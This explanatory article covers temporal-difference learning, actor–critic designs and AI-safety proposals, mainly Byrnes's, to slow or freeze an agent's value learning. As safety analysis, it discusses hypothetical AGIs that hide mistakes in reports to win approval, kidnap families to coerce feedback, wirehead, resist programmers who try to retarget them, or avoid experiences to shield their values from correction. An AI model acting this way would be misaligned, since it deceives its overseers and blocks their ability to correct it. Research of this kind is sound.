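# Limiting how fast a learning agent's values change while its knowledge and skills keep updating

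## How a brain-like learner stores what it knows and what it wants

A learning agent is an animal or machine whose behaviour changes with experience. It acquires knowledge, skills and values, which are its sense of what is worth pursuing. In people, and in any machine that learned the way people do, all three keep changing as long as the agent runs, and one experience can change several at once. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have therefore proposed slowing value learning, ending it at some point, or allowing it only under set conditions, while knowledge and skills keep updating. The proposals draw on neuroscience and on reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward and punishment.

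### Reward, value, knowledge and habit

Suppose a cold, hungry woman walks into a café and eats a cinnamon bun. The warmth and sugar please her at once, and she didn't have to learn to like them. The *reward function* is the fixed rule that scores such events. In animals it consists of innate drives such as hunger and pain. The rule stays the same even though its output varies. For example, a bun scores higher on an empty stomach because hunger is one of the rule's inputs.

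After a few visits, her mood lifts when she turns into Mill Street. Nothing sweet or warm happens at the corner, so her reward function gives no reward there, but she has learned that the corner leads to something good. This has changed her *value function*, the learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. Below, "values" means this learned estimate.

Then a neighbour mentions that the café is closed on Mondays. This fact goes into her *world model*, the learned knowledge of how things are and what follows from what. She no longer plans to go there on Mondays, but she likes the café no less. She can also grow fonder of the café without learning anything new about it.

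By spring she turns left out of her front door without thinking. In reinforcement learning, habits and skills like this belong to the *actor*, the part that learns which actions to take, and the value function belongs to the *critic*, the part that learns how good situations are. When she plans instead of following habit, she uses the world model to imagine where each option leads and the value function to compare the results.

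### How a value changes

The most widely used rule for training a critic compares two guesses made a moment apart. Let V(s) be the present value of situation s, let r be the reward that arrives on leaving it, and let s′ be the situation that comes next. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that lie further off. In words, δ is what the agent just received, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. A positive δ means that things turned out better than expected. The critic then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

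V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size α sets how far. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a bun worth 1, and both values starting at zero, the visits to the café go like this:

| Visit | δ on walking from corner to counter | Value of corner afterwards | δ on eating the bun | Value of counter afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
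| after many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the first visit, only the bun produces a prediction error. From the second visit on, the walk from the corner to the counter produces one too, and value passes backwards from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it. Once the estimates are right, the errors vanish and learning stops until the world changes. If a new baker makes buns that give no pleasure, δ at the counter is −1 and the value there drops to 0.5 after a single visit.

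In the standard actor–critic design, the actor never receives the reward directly. It learns from the same prediction error, δ, as the critic. The critic adjusts its predictions to bring δ towards zero, which makes them more accurate, while the actor adjusts its choices to make positive errors more frequent, which makes them better. A mistake in the critic therefore spreads into the actor's habits.

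Brains contain something that looks much like δ. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that mammals need in order to learn from reward. The neurons fired in bursts when an animal got a reward it had not expected. As the animal learned that a cue came first, the burst shifted from the reward to the cue. A common hypothesis places the critic in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, and the actor in the upper (dorsal) part. This division is probably too simple, because inactivating one region of a rat's dorsal striatum weakens its habits and makes it rely more on deliberate choice, while inactivating a neighbouring region has the reverse effect.

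### Value as a readout

A table with one entry per situation works for two places on one street and for very little else. Larger learners describe each situation by a list of numbers, φ(s), its *representation*, and compute the value from that list:

V(s) = w·φ(s)

Each number in φ(s) measures how strongly one feature is present, and the matching number in w is how much that feature counts for or against. The value is the sum of the products. The weights w are called the *readout*. If the three features are the smell of baking, a quiet room and live music, and w is (0.6, 0.3, −0.4), then a quiet café that smells of baking has φ = (1, 1, 0) and a value of 0.9.

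The TD error now changes the weights instead of a table entry: w ← w + αδφ(s). Suppose a visit to the café is disappointing, with δ = −0.5 and α = 0.1. The weights for baking and quiet each fall by 0.05, the weight for music doesn't change because no music was playing, and the value of the café falls to 0.8. The value of a bakery across town that the woman has never entered, with φ = (1, 0, 0), also falls, from 0.6 to 0.55. This spreading makes a readout useful, because a learner rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. It also means that no value in such a system changes without affecting others.

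The formula also implies that a value can change because the readout w changed or because the representation changed. Suppose the woman learns that a band plays in the café on Fridays. Her representation of the café on a Friday becomes (1, 0, 1), and its value falls from 0.9 to 0.2 although w has not changed.

### The two-subsystem picture

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, proposes where the reward function and the learned parts sit in a brain. Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, writes about how to make "brain-like AGI" safe, meaning artificial general intelligence that learns by principles similar to the brain's. He sorts brain parts by whether they "learn from scratch", meaning that they start life producing useless output and become useful only through experience, as a randomly initialised neural network does.

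He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume passes this test. His Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies its circuits, which do many jobs unrelated to learning, such as raising goosebumps in the cold or co-ordinating the muscles for vomiting. They also send reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. When an animal is undernourished, for instance, these circuits make it feel hungry and begin to reward its cortex for obtaining food. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because similar learning systems receive different rewards.

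The innate part needs its own sensory processing. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead is often a diving bird, and a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. The genome could not have wired this escape response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns which patterns to detect during life, and nothing fixed before birth can specify which of its neurons, if any, will come to respond to expanding dark shapes.

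The same obstacle is harder to overcome for concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce, which no innate circuit can contain but which people find strongly attractive or repellent. Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, each assessor takes input from many neurons in the learning part of the brain and learns to predict one particular signal of the innate part, such as the onset of crying or goosebumps. It comes to rely on the inputs that help it predict that signal and to ignore the rest. There may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors, one of which estimates how good or bad the current thought is overall. In the notation above, each assessor is a readout w from a representation φ that the cortex has learned, and the one for overall goodness corresponds to the critic.

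In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes describes a circuit for predictions over minutes, such as the expectation of eating soon, that works much like TD learning. His model differs from the textbook version in two ways. First, it combines the actor and the world model in one component, roughly the cortex, which generates thoughts and plans for the assessors to judge. Second, the innate part can either accept the critic's estimate or overrule it. This would be useful when, for example, an animal that has learned to expect something bad from a very salty taste becomes short of salt. The old estimate is negative, but the innate circuits can register both the need for salt and the prediction that salt is coming, and issue a positive signal.

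Byrnes's two-part division of the brain differs from the triune brain theory, the "lizard brain" idea that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. That theory stacked a reptilian core, an emotional layer and a reasoning cortex in order of evolutionary age. Byrnes calls it rubbish. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers, and he thinks even the fruit fly has a counterpart to the learning cortex, called the mushroom body. In his version, both parts of the brain are ancient and have grown more elaborate since.

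### What the evidence supports and what is conjecture

The best-supported claim is that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem drive specific behaviours. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic neurons in mice that make isolation unpleasant and company attractive, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech traced another hypothalamic circuit that controls mating. Asterisk also cites a 2023 paper in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this pattern if these regions held many special-purpose instructions and the cortex held a general learning method, but the evidence is indirect because a region can have many cell types for other reasons.

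A young songbird memorises a tutor's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward signal depends on something the bird learned, which fits Byrnes's claim that innate circuits draw on learned predictors. This dependence also makes the line between a fixed reward function and a learned value function less sharp in a real brain than in the equations.

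Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes, who thinks it does, writes that those who would probably agree include computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, and many who build computer models of the cortex. He says most evolutionary psychologists disagree, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. So do people who compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already pretrained. Byrnes also argues that the learning part must matter for intelligence because the forebrain region that largely overlaps with it takes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. Those figures are compatible with either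 side's view of how the tissue gets its abilities.

Byrnes's boldest claim is that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. He argues for this partly with a thought experiment about MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward. If its reward were always zero, it would play random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. This is a good reason to think that a learner of this type needs some source of reward, but to locate that source in the human brain, Byrnes relies on rodent studies and an expectation that people are similar. The Thought Assessors are also a hypothesis. The Asterisk essayist, who proposed a related idea in 2016 and clearly admires this one, calls the theory far from validated in its details and thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects.

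Most of these doubts, even if correct, leave open the question of how quickly values should change. If Pinker is right about the cortex, a person still comes to like a particular café through experience, and the brain still has to store that preference in some learned quantity.

### Learning that does not stop at release

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They fix the weights when they release the model. If the model was trained on text stating that a certain café closes on Mondays, that fact altered its weights. When a user mentions the same fact after release, it affects only the model's temporary activity in that conversation, and the next conversation starts from the same weights. Developers can change the weights by training and releasing a new version.

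The woman on Mill Street has no such division. She learns about Mondays by the same process at six and at sixty, and a person who lost that ability would have severe amnesia. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to work this way because a single learning process then handles every new fact, early or late. Asterisk describes current AI as incapable of fully continuous learning. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties they would like a lifelong learner to have, and they know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed them all. They want an agent that learns during a single uninterrupted life, with no signal when one task ends and another begins, and no resets that undo what it did.

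In a model with fixed weights, the training that shaped its preferences ends on a known date, and later tests use the same weights that users will get. In a continual learner, the critic keeps receiving errors, so w may be different next year. The agent also influences what it learns because, as Meinert and colleagues point out, its current behaviour determines which situations and learning signals it encounters. For example, a woman who no longer likes cafés stops visiting them, so she never finds out that the old baker came back.

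*Plasticity* is the capacity of a connection or parameter to change with experience. It is broader than learning from scratch, since innate circuits have some plasticity too, though Asterisk's essay describes it as tiny compared with the cortex's. Every continual learner faces the *stability–plasticity trade-off*, because it has to take in new experience without losing what is still useful. Too little stability leads to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning damages older abilities. A temporary form of this is the *stability gap*, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply and later recovers. The opposite failure is *loss of plasticity*, in which the changes left by earlier learning gradually reduce the ability to learn more.

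The step size α illustrates the trade-off. If it stays constant, values keep fluctuating with recent events, even in a world that has stopped changing. If it shrinks steadily towards zero, values settle, but they respond less and less when the world does change. An agent can also look stable without resolving this trade-off. It can stop updating, which gives up plasticity altogether, or it can replay all its past experience or keep a separate model for every task, which requires storage and computation that grow without limit.

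Engineers usually discuss the trade-off for skills and knowledge, but it also applies to the critic. Meinert and colleagues want a lifelong agent to have ten properties, including the ability to revise how it weighs delays, risks and competing objectives as conditions and priorities change. An agent whose value learning had stopped permanently would lack that ability.

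## The argument for limiting value learning, and four ways to do it

Some researchers would give up part of an agent's ability to learn values, because a critic that keeps learning ends up close to the reward function. If the reward function has a flaw, the agent's values take on that flaw too.

### Over-updating

Suppose a company builds a brain-like AGI to write reports for its staff, and the programmers make human feedback part of the reward function, so the AGI gets a reward of 1 whenever a person approves of its work. Honest reports, which admit mistakes, are approved 80% of the time, so the value the critic assigns them rises from zero and levels off around 0.8, where the prediction errors average zero. Then one day the AGI leaves a mistake out of a report and nobody notices. Reports that hide mistakes are approved 95% of the time, so their value climbs towards 0.95 and the AGI begins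 to prefer them. The critic is working correctly, because it has learned to predict approval accurately, but the staff wanted good reports and the reward function measured approval.

Better knowledge makes the problem worse, because it lets the AGI work out ways of winning approval that it has never tried. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines an AGI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give positive feedback. Rewarding signs of happiness instead doesn't help, because the AGI could alter people to show more happiness and less distress. It might also seize control of its own reward signal, which researchers call *wireheading*. Scoring well in a way the designers never intended is called *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. *Over-updating* is learning in which the agent's values follow the reward function until the agent exploits the function's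 flaws.

Byrnes asks his readers to write down a reward function that would make an AGI support human well-being, and promises to show how an AGI could game it. This doesn't prove that every reward function has a serious flaw, but one flaw is enough for an AGI to exploit. He also expects that a designer who blocks one exploit will face another. The chemist Leslie Orgel used to say that evolution is cleverer than you are, and Byrnes thinks the same of any learning algorithm.

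The term "inner alignment" can hide this problem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, Byrnes defines it as having a value function whose estimate of a plan agrees with the reward the plan eventually brings. By that definition, the AGI that hides its mistakes is becoming more inner-aligned. The failure is in outer alignment, the match between the reward function and what the designers wanted. Byrnes connects this with Goodhart's law, which he takes to imply that a motivation slightly different from the intended one can lead to wildly different outcomes.

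### The argument in four premises

Since learning facts and acquiring desires are separate processes in Byrnes's picture, he asks whether designers could turn one of them off. He thinks an AGI that stopped learning facts could do nothing important, but that turning off the learning of desires, at least in some situations, "seems less crazy". The hope is that the AGI would then never acquire the desires that lead it to game its reward. For this to work, four premises have to be true:

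1. The agent stores or learns its values apart from its knowledge.
2. The agent can keep gaining knowledge and skill without revising its values.
3. The values are good at the time when the designers fix them.
4. Fixed value parameters keep meaning the same thing as the agent's knowledge grows.

If values and knowledge share the same parameters, designers cannot freeze one while the other keeps updating. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have separate learned structures for beliefs and desires, with many connections between them, because its programmers would write the two structures as separate parts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects a single larger structure that contains both implicitly.

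Byrnes's answer to whether skill can keep growing is "maybe". An agent that plans can use a new fact immediately, without any change in what it wants. Habits and other learned shortcuts do need value updates, because they store the results of earlier planning. If an AGI needs such updates, he thinks designers could probably keep the resulting desires too weak to outweigh the important ones. That depends on how much of an AGI's ability would come from planning and how much from stored shortcuts, which nobody can yet measure.

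Freezing preserves bad values as well as good ones, so the values have to be good when the designers fix them. A frozen weight is also useful only while the feature it multiplies stays the same. If the woman on Mill Street has a fixed weight of 0.6 on the smell of baking, and that feature gradually starts responding to burning toast, she will come to like the smell of burning toast.

### Slowing down and stopping

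Designers can limit value learning in four ways by changing the step size α in the update rule w ← w + αδφ(s). They can keep α small at all times, set it to zero after a certain date, set it to zero for some weights only, or set it to zero except under stated conditions.

Making the learning rate α small delays over-updating. With α = 0.5, a value that starts at zero covers nine-tenths of the distance to its target in four updates, and with α = 0.01 it takes 230. The target is the same in both cases, so an AGI that runs for long enough will still come to prefer the reports that hide mistakes, but its staff have more time to notice the problem and repair the reward function.

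Setting α to zero everywhere on a certain date resembles *early stopping*, a standard technique in machine learning. A network that trains on noisy examples tends to learn the broad pattern first and the noise later, so engineers stop training in between. For values, the hope would be that the AGI learns what its designers meant before it learns how to exploit what they wrote. Wentworth described something similar in 2020. He imagined that a model of human values would be simpler than a model of how people had collected the feedback, even though the second would fit the feedback better, and that adding some noise would steer the AI towards the simpler one.

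Byrnes thinks a global stop is too crude. He compares two lessons an AGI might learn, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so he doubts that the good lesson is simpler. He is also fairly sure the AGI would learn the bad one first, because it can immediately see people's annoyance when they catch someone misleading them. If the first update teaches the wrong lesson, there is no good time to stop. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he considers an AGI that first wins approval honestly and later by sneaky means, so that a well-timed intervention could lock in the honesty. He doubts that it would happen in that order, since seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

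The AGI that wrote reports learned in the convenient order only because it happened to try honest ones first. Large exploits probably come late. Kidnapping, for example, takes considerable planning skill, and a global stop might well prevent it. Byrnes's objection concerns small deceptions that are available from the start. It depends on his reasoning about which lesson is easier to learn, and he offers no experiment to support that reasoning.

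Chatbot developers already use a different kind of limit. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a model on a reward estimated from people's ratings, and penalise it for moving far from the behaviour that people rated, because the estimate is unreliable elsewhere. This restricts what the model does, whereas Byrnes wants to restrict what an agent desires. An agent can desire something without acting on it. Byrnes, for example, has long wanted to visit Paris but has never gone. He also expects a useful AGI to carry out plans that nobody has seen before, which a limit on behaviour would prevent.

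### Choosing a value and protecting it

Designers who protect only some of an agent's values need at least one worth protecting. In 2023 Byrnes proposed installing one by hand, in what he called a plan for "mediocre" alignment. His example is a teenager who becomes a fan of the moon after the person she most admires tells her it is wonderful. Moon posters and trading cards now appeal to her too, because the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. The idea of a villain blowing up the moon upsets her. This single change to her critic has altered how she judges many plans.

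The plan for an AGI does the same with a concept such as "human flourishing". Programmers first train the AGI for general ability until its world model contains the concept. Then they look for the activity pattern that encodes it, for example by showing the AGI videos and recording which units become active when someone says the words. They have to check that the pattern stands for flourishing and not just for a person saying "flourishing". Next they edit the critic so that this concept has a very high value, perhaps after setting all other values to zero. Finally they turn off value learning or, which Byrnes thinks is more realistic, alter it so that this value can never fade and no other can become comparably strong.

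Byrnes chose flourishing over a concept like "I am being helpful" for a practical reason. To find the activity that encodes sincere helpfulness, programmers would have to observe the AGI while it was being sincerely helpful, but an AGI that was only pretending would act the same way.

Byrnes also considered whether an AGI that valued only flourishing would forget to charge its batteries. A perfect planner would charge them, because it would see that it can't help anyone flourish with flat batteries. Real agents probably need to attach some value directly to useful steps. Byrnes suggested letting such values grow back from the value of flourishing. He hoped they would stay weaker than it, though he admitted that the AGI might end up pursuing them at the expense of flourishing. The plan therefore lets value learning continue and relies on flourishing remaining the AGI's strongest value.

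The AGI would have little reason to deceive itself into believing that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its present values, which concern whether people are actually flourishing. The timing is harder, because programmers would have to act after the AGI understood the concept of flourishing but before it was willing and able to stop them.

In 2023 Byrnes said he did not know whether the plan would lead to a good future. He has since become more pessimistic, mainly because a concept like flourishing is a loose bundle of associations that shifts as the AGI learns.

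Wentworth made a similar proposal in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". *Interpretability* is the study of what an AI system's internal activity encodes. Wentworth assumes that a trained AI will have concepts that match human ones, and that it will contain a search process that looks for ways to achieve a goal and would work equally well for another goal. With good enough interpretability tools, people would find the concept they want the AI to pursue, find the search process, and rewire the process to aim at the concept. They would probably have to do this repeatedly during training, while the search process was only partly formed, or a badly aimed AI might develop in the meantime.

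The method appeals to Wentworth because people would set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose the goal, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be disastrous.

Readers of the essay questioned whether such a search process would exist. Search programs depend on *heuristics*, rules of thumb about which options are worth examining, and one critic argued that these are usually specific to the goal. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose tables of solved endgames would be useless if its aim changed from winning to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that there are general ways to produce heuristics. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a helpful guide between any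 two points. He also argued that people redirect a general search process all the time, citing tasks a colleague had done at work, such as finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first critic granted that an AI could work this way but still expected most of its ability to be specialised.

This disagreement matters for the premise about skill. If heuristics belong to particular goals, an AI with a newly installed goal has to relearn which options are promising. Part of this is learning how good situations are, which is what a critic learns, so designers could not stop value learning when they install the goal without leaving the AI unskilled at pursuing it. The AI's concept of human values may also be very imprecise. The essay *the pointer resolution problem* notes that systems learn to represent things only as precisely as their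 training objective requires.

Seth Herd, who also writes about AI alignment, argued in 2024 that Byrnes's plan and Wentworth's belong to one family, which he called *goals selected from learned knowledge*. The third member of the family is an agent built on a language model, whose goal people state in words. In each case the system first learns about the world by whatever method works best, and people then pick its goal from the concepts it has acquired. Herd compared this to teaching an alien what kindness is. People could show it many kind acts and hope it drew the right conclusion, or they could read its mind and call out "That!" when it thought of kindness. The first way is like training with rewards. Herd expects learning by prediction to produce richer concepts to choose from, because an agent that learns this way finds out in detail what happened, whereas a reward is a single number.

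Training with rewards may also work largely by selecting among concepts the network already has, in which case the two approaches differ less than Herd suggests. He concedes a more serious difficulty, which is that what a goal means in practice changes if any part of the network keeps learning. Partly for this reason he favours goals such as "do what I mean, and check with me", and he expects people to try to keep direct control and the ability to modify the system. If people can revise the goal, getting the values right at the start matters less.

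### Learning about people only when people are present

Byrnes thinks the brain already uses the last kind of limit, in which learning happens only under certain conditions. In his thought experiment, a supernatural being offers a man a button each day and promises that nobody will ever find out whether he pressed it. On the first day, pressing it would save 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien so distant that no signal could ever pass between them. The deals get worse, and by the tenth day, pressing the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens and get the man's wife a small bubble tea. Byrnes would press it on the first day and refuse on the tenth. Over a similar series, an AGI whose reward depended only on outward events would instead come to value breaking rules more each time it broke one unnoticed and benefited.

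Byrnes's explanation of the difference draws on a hypothesis from his *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Innate circuits in the brainstem detect faces, voices, ways of walking and other signs of a person, and together they raise a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). One of the Thought Assessors learns to predict this flag, and its output can also raise the flag by itself. When a woman thinks about a friend abroad, the predictor raises the flag and her social instincts respond, even if she is alone.

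Ordinary learning would soon destroy this ability. Suppose the predictor's output is 0.9 when she thinks about her friend. The innate detectors find nobody there, so they give the predictor a target of 0. If it learned from that target with a step size of 0.1, its output would fall to 0.81, then 0.73, and after thirty such thoughts to about 0.04. She would stop caring about people whenever they were out of sight. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this by setting the predictor's learning rate to zero when the innate detectors find no person, while still using the predictor's output.

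He describes a similar control for fear. If a man's brainstem detects a spider while he is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, he could learn to be alarmed by Taylor Swift. To prevent this, a reflex turns his eyes and attention to the spider, and the predictor learns only while he is attending to what he sees.

Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid" in his own mind. He feels "pretty good" about the control of learning rates, and describes the specific social circuits he builds from it as much more speculative. He does not know how the brain would change the rate. It might cancel the error signal or use a separate chemical signal, perhaps acetylcholine. The hypothesis offers only indirect support for limits on value learning, because the part that stops learning is a detector of people. The detector's output affects when the reward function responds, and the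 critic keeps learning from those rewards.

The same arrangement can preserve mistakes. If the idea of a spider alone sets off a man's alarm, his brain doesn't mark the alarm as unjustified when the spider turns out to be harmless. He may still be afraid after seeing thousands of garden spiders, and he may need carefully designed exposure therapy. Byrnes takes this example from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who calls such beliefs "trapped priors".

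In *Perils*, Byrnes suggested that pausing some updates partly explains why people can be kind when nobody is watching. He corrected this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he stands by what he wrote about the button but thinks he was wrong to infer a general link between pausing updates and kindness. The man refuses to destroy the planet because his reward function responds to his belief about whether the aliens are happy. Pausing updates by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. An AGI that had learned only to seek approval would go on seeking it, even if it then learned under the same conditions as the brain's detector of people.

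### Why both continuing and stopping go wrong

The correction leaves Byrnes with what he calls "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose an AGI learns its gut reactions from some source that labels situations as good or bad, honest or dishonest. If the reactions keep updating, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant by them, and the reactions will follow the labels. If the reactions stop updating, they will no longer mean what they used to as the world changes and the AGI's understanding grows. He also describes a second dilemma, about whether to lock in particular values such as the wrongness of torture.

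Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He used to reject one approach because of the first problem, turn to another, reject that because of the second, and conclude that there was no solution. He now thinks that was a mistake, because human societies face the same choice and would face it even if nobody could ever build an AGI. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to let the learning continue, as it does in people. He would most like to see an AGI that studies the dangers of advanced AI and discusses the options with people. This would postpone some of the most disruptive changes until the AGI was already working on the problem. He admits that hard philosophical thinking could upset its concepts even without new technology.

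Byrnes also expects the AGI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it, so the agent would limit its own value learning. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them, and an AGI could avoid certain experiences for the same reason. Its designers would welcome this if its values were good by then, but the same caution would keep anyone from correcting bad ones.

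## Different learning rates for values, skills and knowledge

The mildest way to limit value learning is to slow it down while knowledge and skills change at full speed. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied actors and critics that learn at different speeds since the 1990s, but they did so to prove that an agent's behaviour settles on something good. Most of their proofs require the critic to learn faster than the actor.

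### Why the critic usually learns faster

How much reward will follow from a situation depends on what the agent does next. In a woman's first week of learning to ski, the top of a steep run is a bad place for her to be, because she falls all the way down. Two years later it is a good place because her skill has improved, though the slope and her reward function are the same. If her critic lags behind her skill, it keeps estimating the run's value as if she were a beginner, and her actor learns from those estimates.

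Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, avoided this problem by making the actor's steps small compared with the critic's. If α_k is the critic's step size at update k and β_k is the actor's, their conditions are

Σα_k = Σβ_k = ∞, Σα_k² < ∞, Σβ_k² < ∞, and Σ(β_k/α_k)^d < ∞ for some d > 0.

Because each set of steps adds up to infinity, neither learner's steps can shrink so fast that it stops short of where it is heading. The steps still shrink fast enough for random errors to average out, because their squares have a finite sum. The last condition makes the actor's steps shrink toward zero relative to the critic's. For example, α_k = 1/k^0.6 and β_k = 1/k meet all these conditions. After 10,000 updates the critic's step is about 40 times the actor's, and after a million it is about 250 times.

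If the actor stopped changing, the critic would settle on values that fit the actor's current behaviour. Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that when the actor changes slowly enough, the gap between the critic's values and those settled values shrinks to zero, so the actor ends up learning from nearly correct scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the mathematics to Vivek Borkar's 1997 theory of two learning processes that run at different speeds and affect each other. In the version used in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), the fast process follows an equilibrium that depends on the slow one, and the slow process moves toward points where it would stop if the fast one were always at equilibrium.

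The proof guarantees only that the actor approaches behaviour that no small adjustment would improve, which may still be far from the best possible. The proof also needs the critic's features to cover every direction in which the actor's parameters can change its behaviour. Otherwise, errors in the critic could push the actor the wrong way. This is a problem for anyone who wants to stop value learning, because an actor that gains new abilities may need a critic with new features, and someone or something has to set the weights on those features.

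### Making the critic the slow learner

A designer who wants stable values would reverse the order, making the critic learn more slowly than the actor. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) proved in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* that learning still converges this way, at least for an agent that keeps a separate table entry for each situation.

When the critic learns faster than the actor, the agent approximates the classical method of *policy iteration*, repeatedly evaluating its current behaviour and then improving it. When the critic learns more slowly, the agent approximates *value iteration*, another classical method. The actor finds the best action according to the current values, and then the critic moves those values slightly towards what that action brings. This is close to what a safety-minded designer would want, because the agent's habits adapt fully to values that hardly change.

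Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two on simulated grids, averaging over five runs of 100 million steps each. The value error in the table is the distance between the critic's estimates and the best achievable values, so lower is better.

| Grid and type of critic | Average reward, fast critic | Average reward, slow critic | Value error, fast critic | Value error, slow critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
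| 1,000 positions, table | 91.6 | 92.2 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| 10,000 positions, table | 88.7 | 88.8 | 370.1 | 155.5 |
| 10,000 positions, neural network | 77.3 | 76.9 | 8,028.8 | 7,899.7 |

The rewards hardly differ. The slow critic's estimates were more accurate in some settings, but the errors were equal with other step sizes on the 1,000-position grid. Bhatnagar and colleagues do not conclude that any method is clearly better.

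When the actor learns slowly, the critic's task is almost linear, which suits a readout of the form V = w·φ. If the order is reversed and the actor learns faster than the critic, the best action can switch abruptly as the values change, and the usual guarantees for readouts no longer apply. Bhatnagar and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because engineers who use neural networks have already given up those guarantees. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) has since analysed a slow critic that computes values from features. Some proofs need no separation of speeds. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (2020) lets the actor and critic take steps of comparable size, which is closer to many algorithms in use.

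A slow critic can therefore work, but the same proof shows why it offers little safety. Bhatnagar and colleagues' critic ends up within a small margin of the best values achievable under the reward function, and for the AGI that earns approval for its reports, those values favour hiding mistakes.

### The same destination, later

A slower critic reaches the same values later, and a single weight shows how much later. Suppose w starts at 0 and the reward function pulls it towards 1 by the rule

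w ← w + α(1 − w)

so that after n updates w = 1 − (1 − α)^n. The table gives the number of updates that w needs to cover a given share of the distance.

| α | Half | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Dividing the step size by 100 multiplies the delay by about 100. The delay is measured in updates, not time, so an agent that updated its values once a second would cover half the distance in under twelve minutes, even with α = 0.001.

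To change the end point, designers would have to break the first of Konda and Tsitsiklis's conditions, which requires the steps to add up to infinity. Suppose α starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a tenth after every update. The steps then add up to 1, and w settles at about 0.64, or at about 0.28 if it started at −1, so the final value depends on the starting value. Theorists rule out such schedules because they want a learner to recover from a bad start, but a designer who trusts the agent's early values would choose one to preserve them. The effect is a gradual version of stopping value updates on a set date, and it preserves bad early values too.

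Choosing the schedule is difficult too. Engineers often tune settings like step sizes by running an agent through its whole life many times. Meinert and colleagues object that this uses information an agent with only one life could never have. The designers of a long-lived AGI would have to decide how fast its values should settle before knowing what it would encounter.

### Devices that slow value estimates for stability

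Engineers already slow down parts of value learning to keep training stable. A critic learns to match the target r + γV(s′), which includes its own estimate V(s′). A readout spreads every correction to similar situations, so raising the value of one situation can raise the value of the next, which raises the target for the first again. The estimates can then keep rising beyond anything the agent has experienced.

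The deep Q-network, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, reduces this problem with a *target network*. This is a second copy of the value estimator, which the program uses only to compute V(s′). The copy stays fixed for thousands of updates, and then the program replaces it with the current version. Other programs use *averaged weights*, in which the copy w̄ follows the critic's weights gradually:

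w̄ ← (1 − τ)w̄ + τw

With τ = 0.005, a common choice, the copy covers half the distance to a fixed w in 139 updates. Some programs also use *delayed policy updates*, in which the critic updates two or more times for each actor update, so the actor doesn't learn from scores the critic is about to correct.

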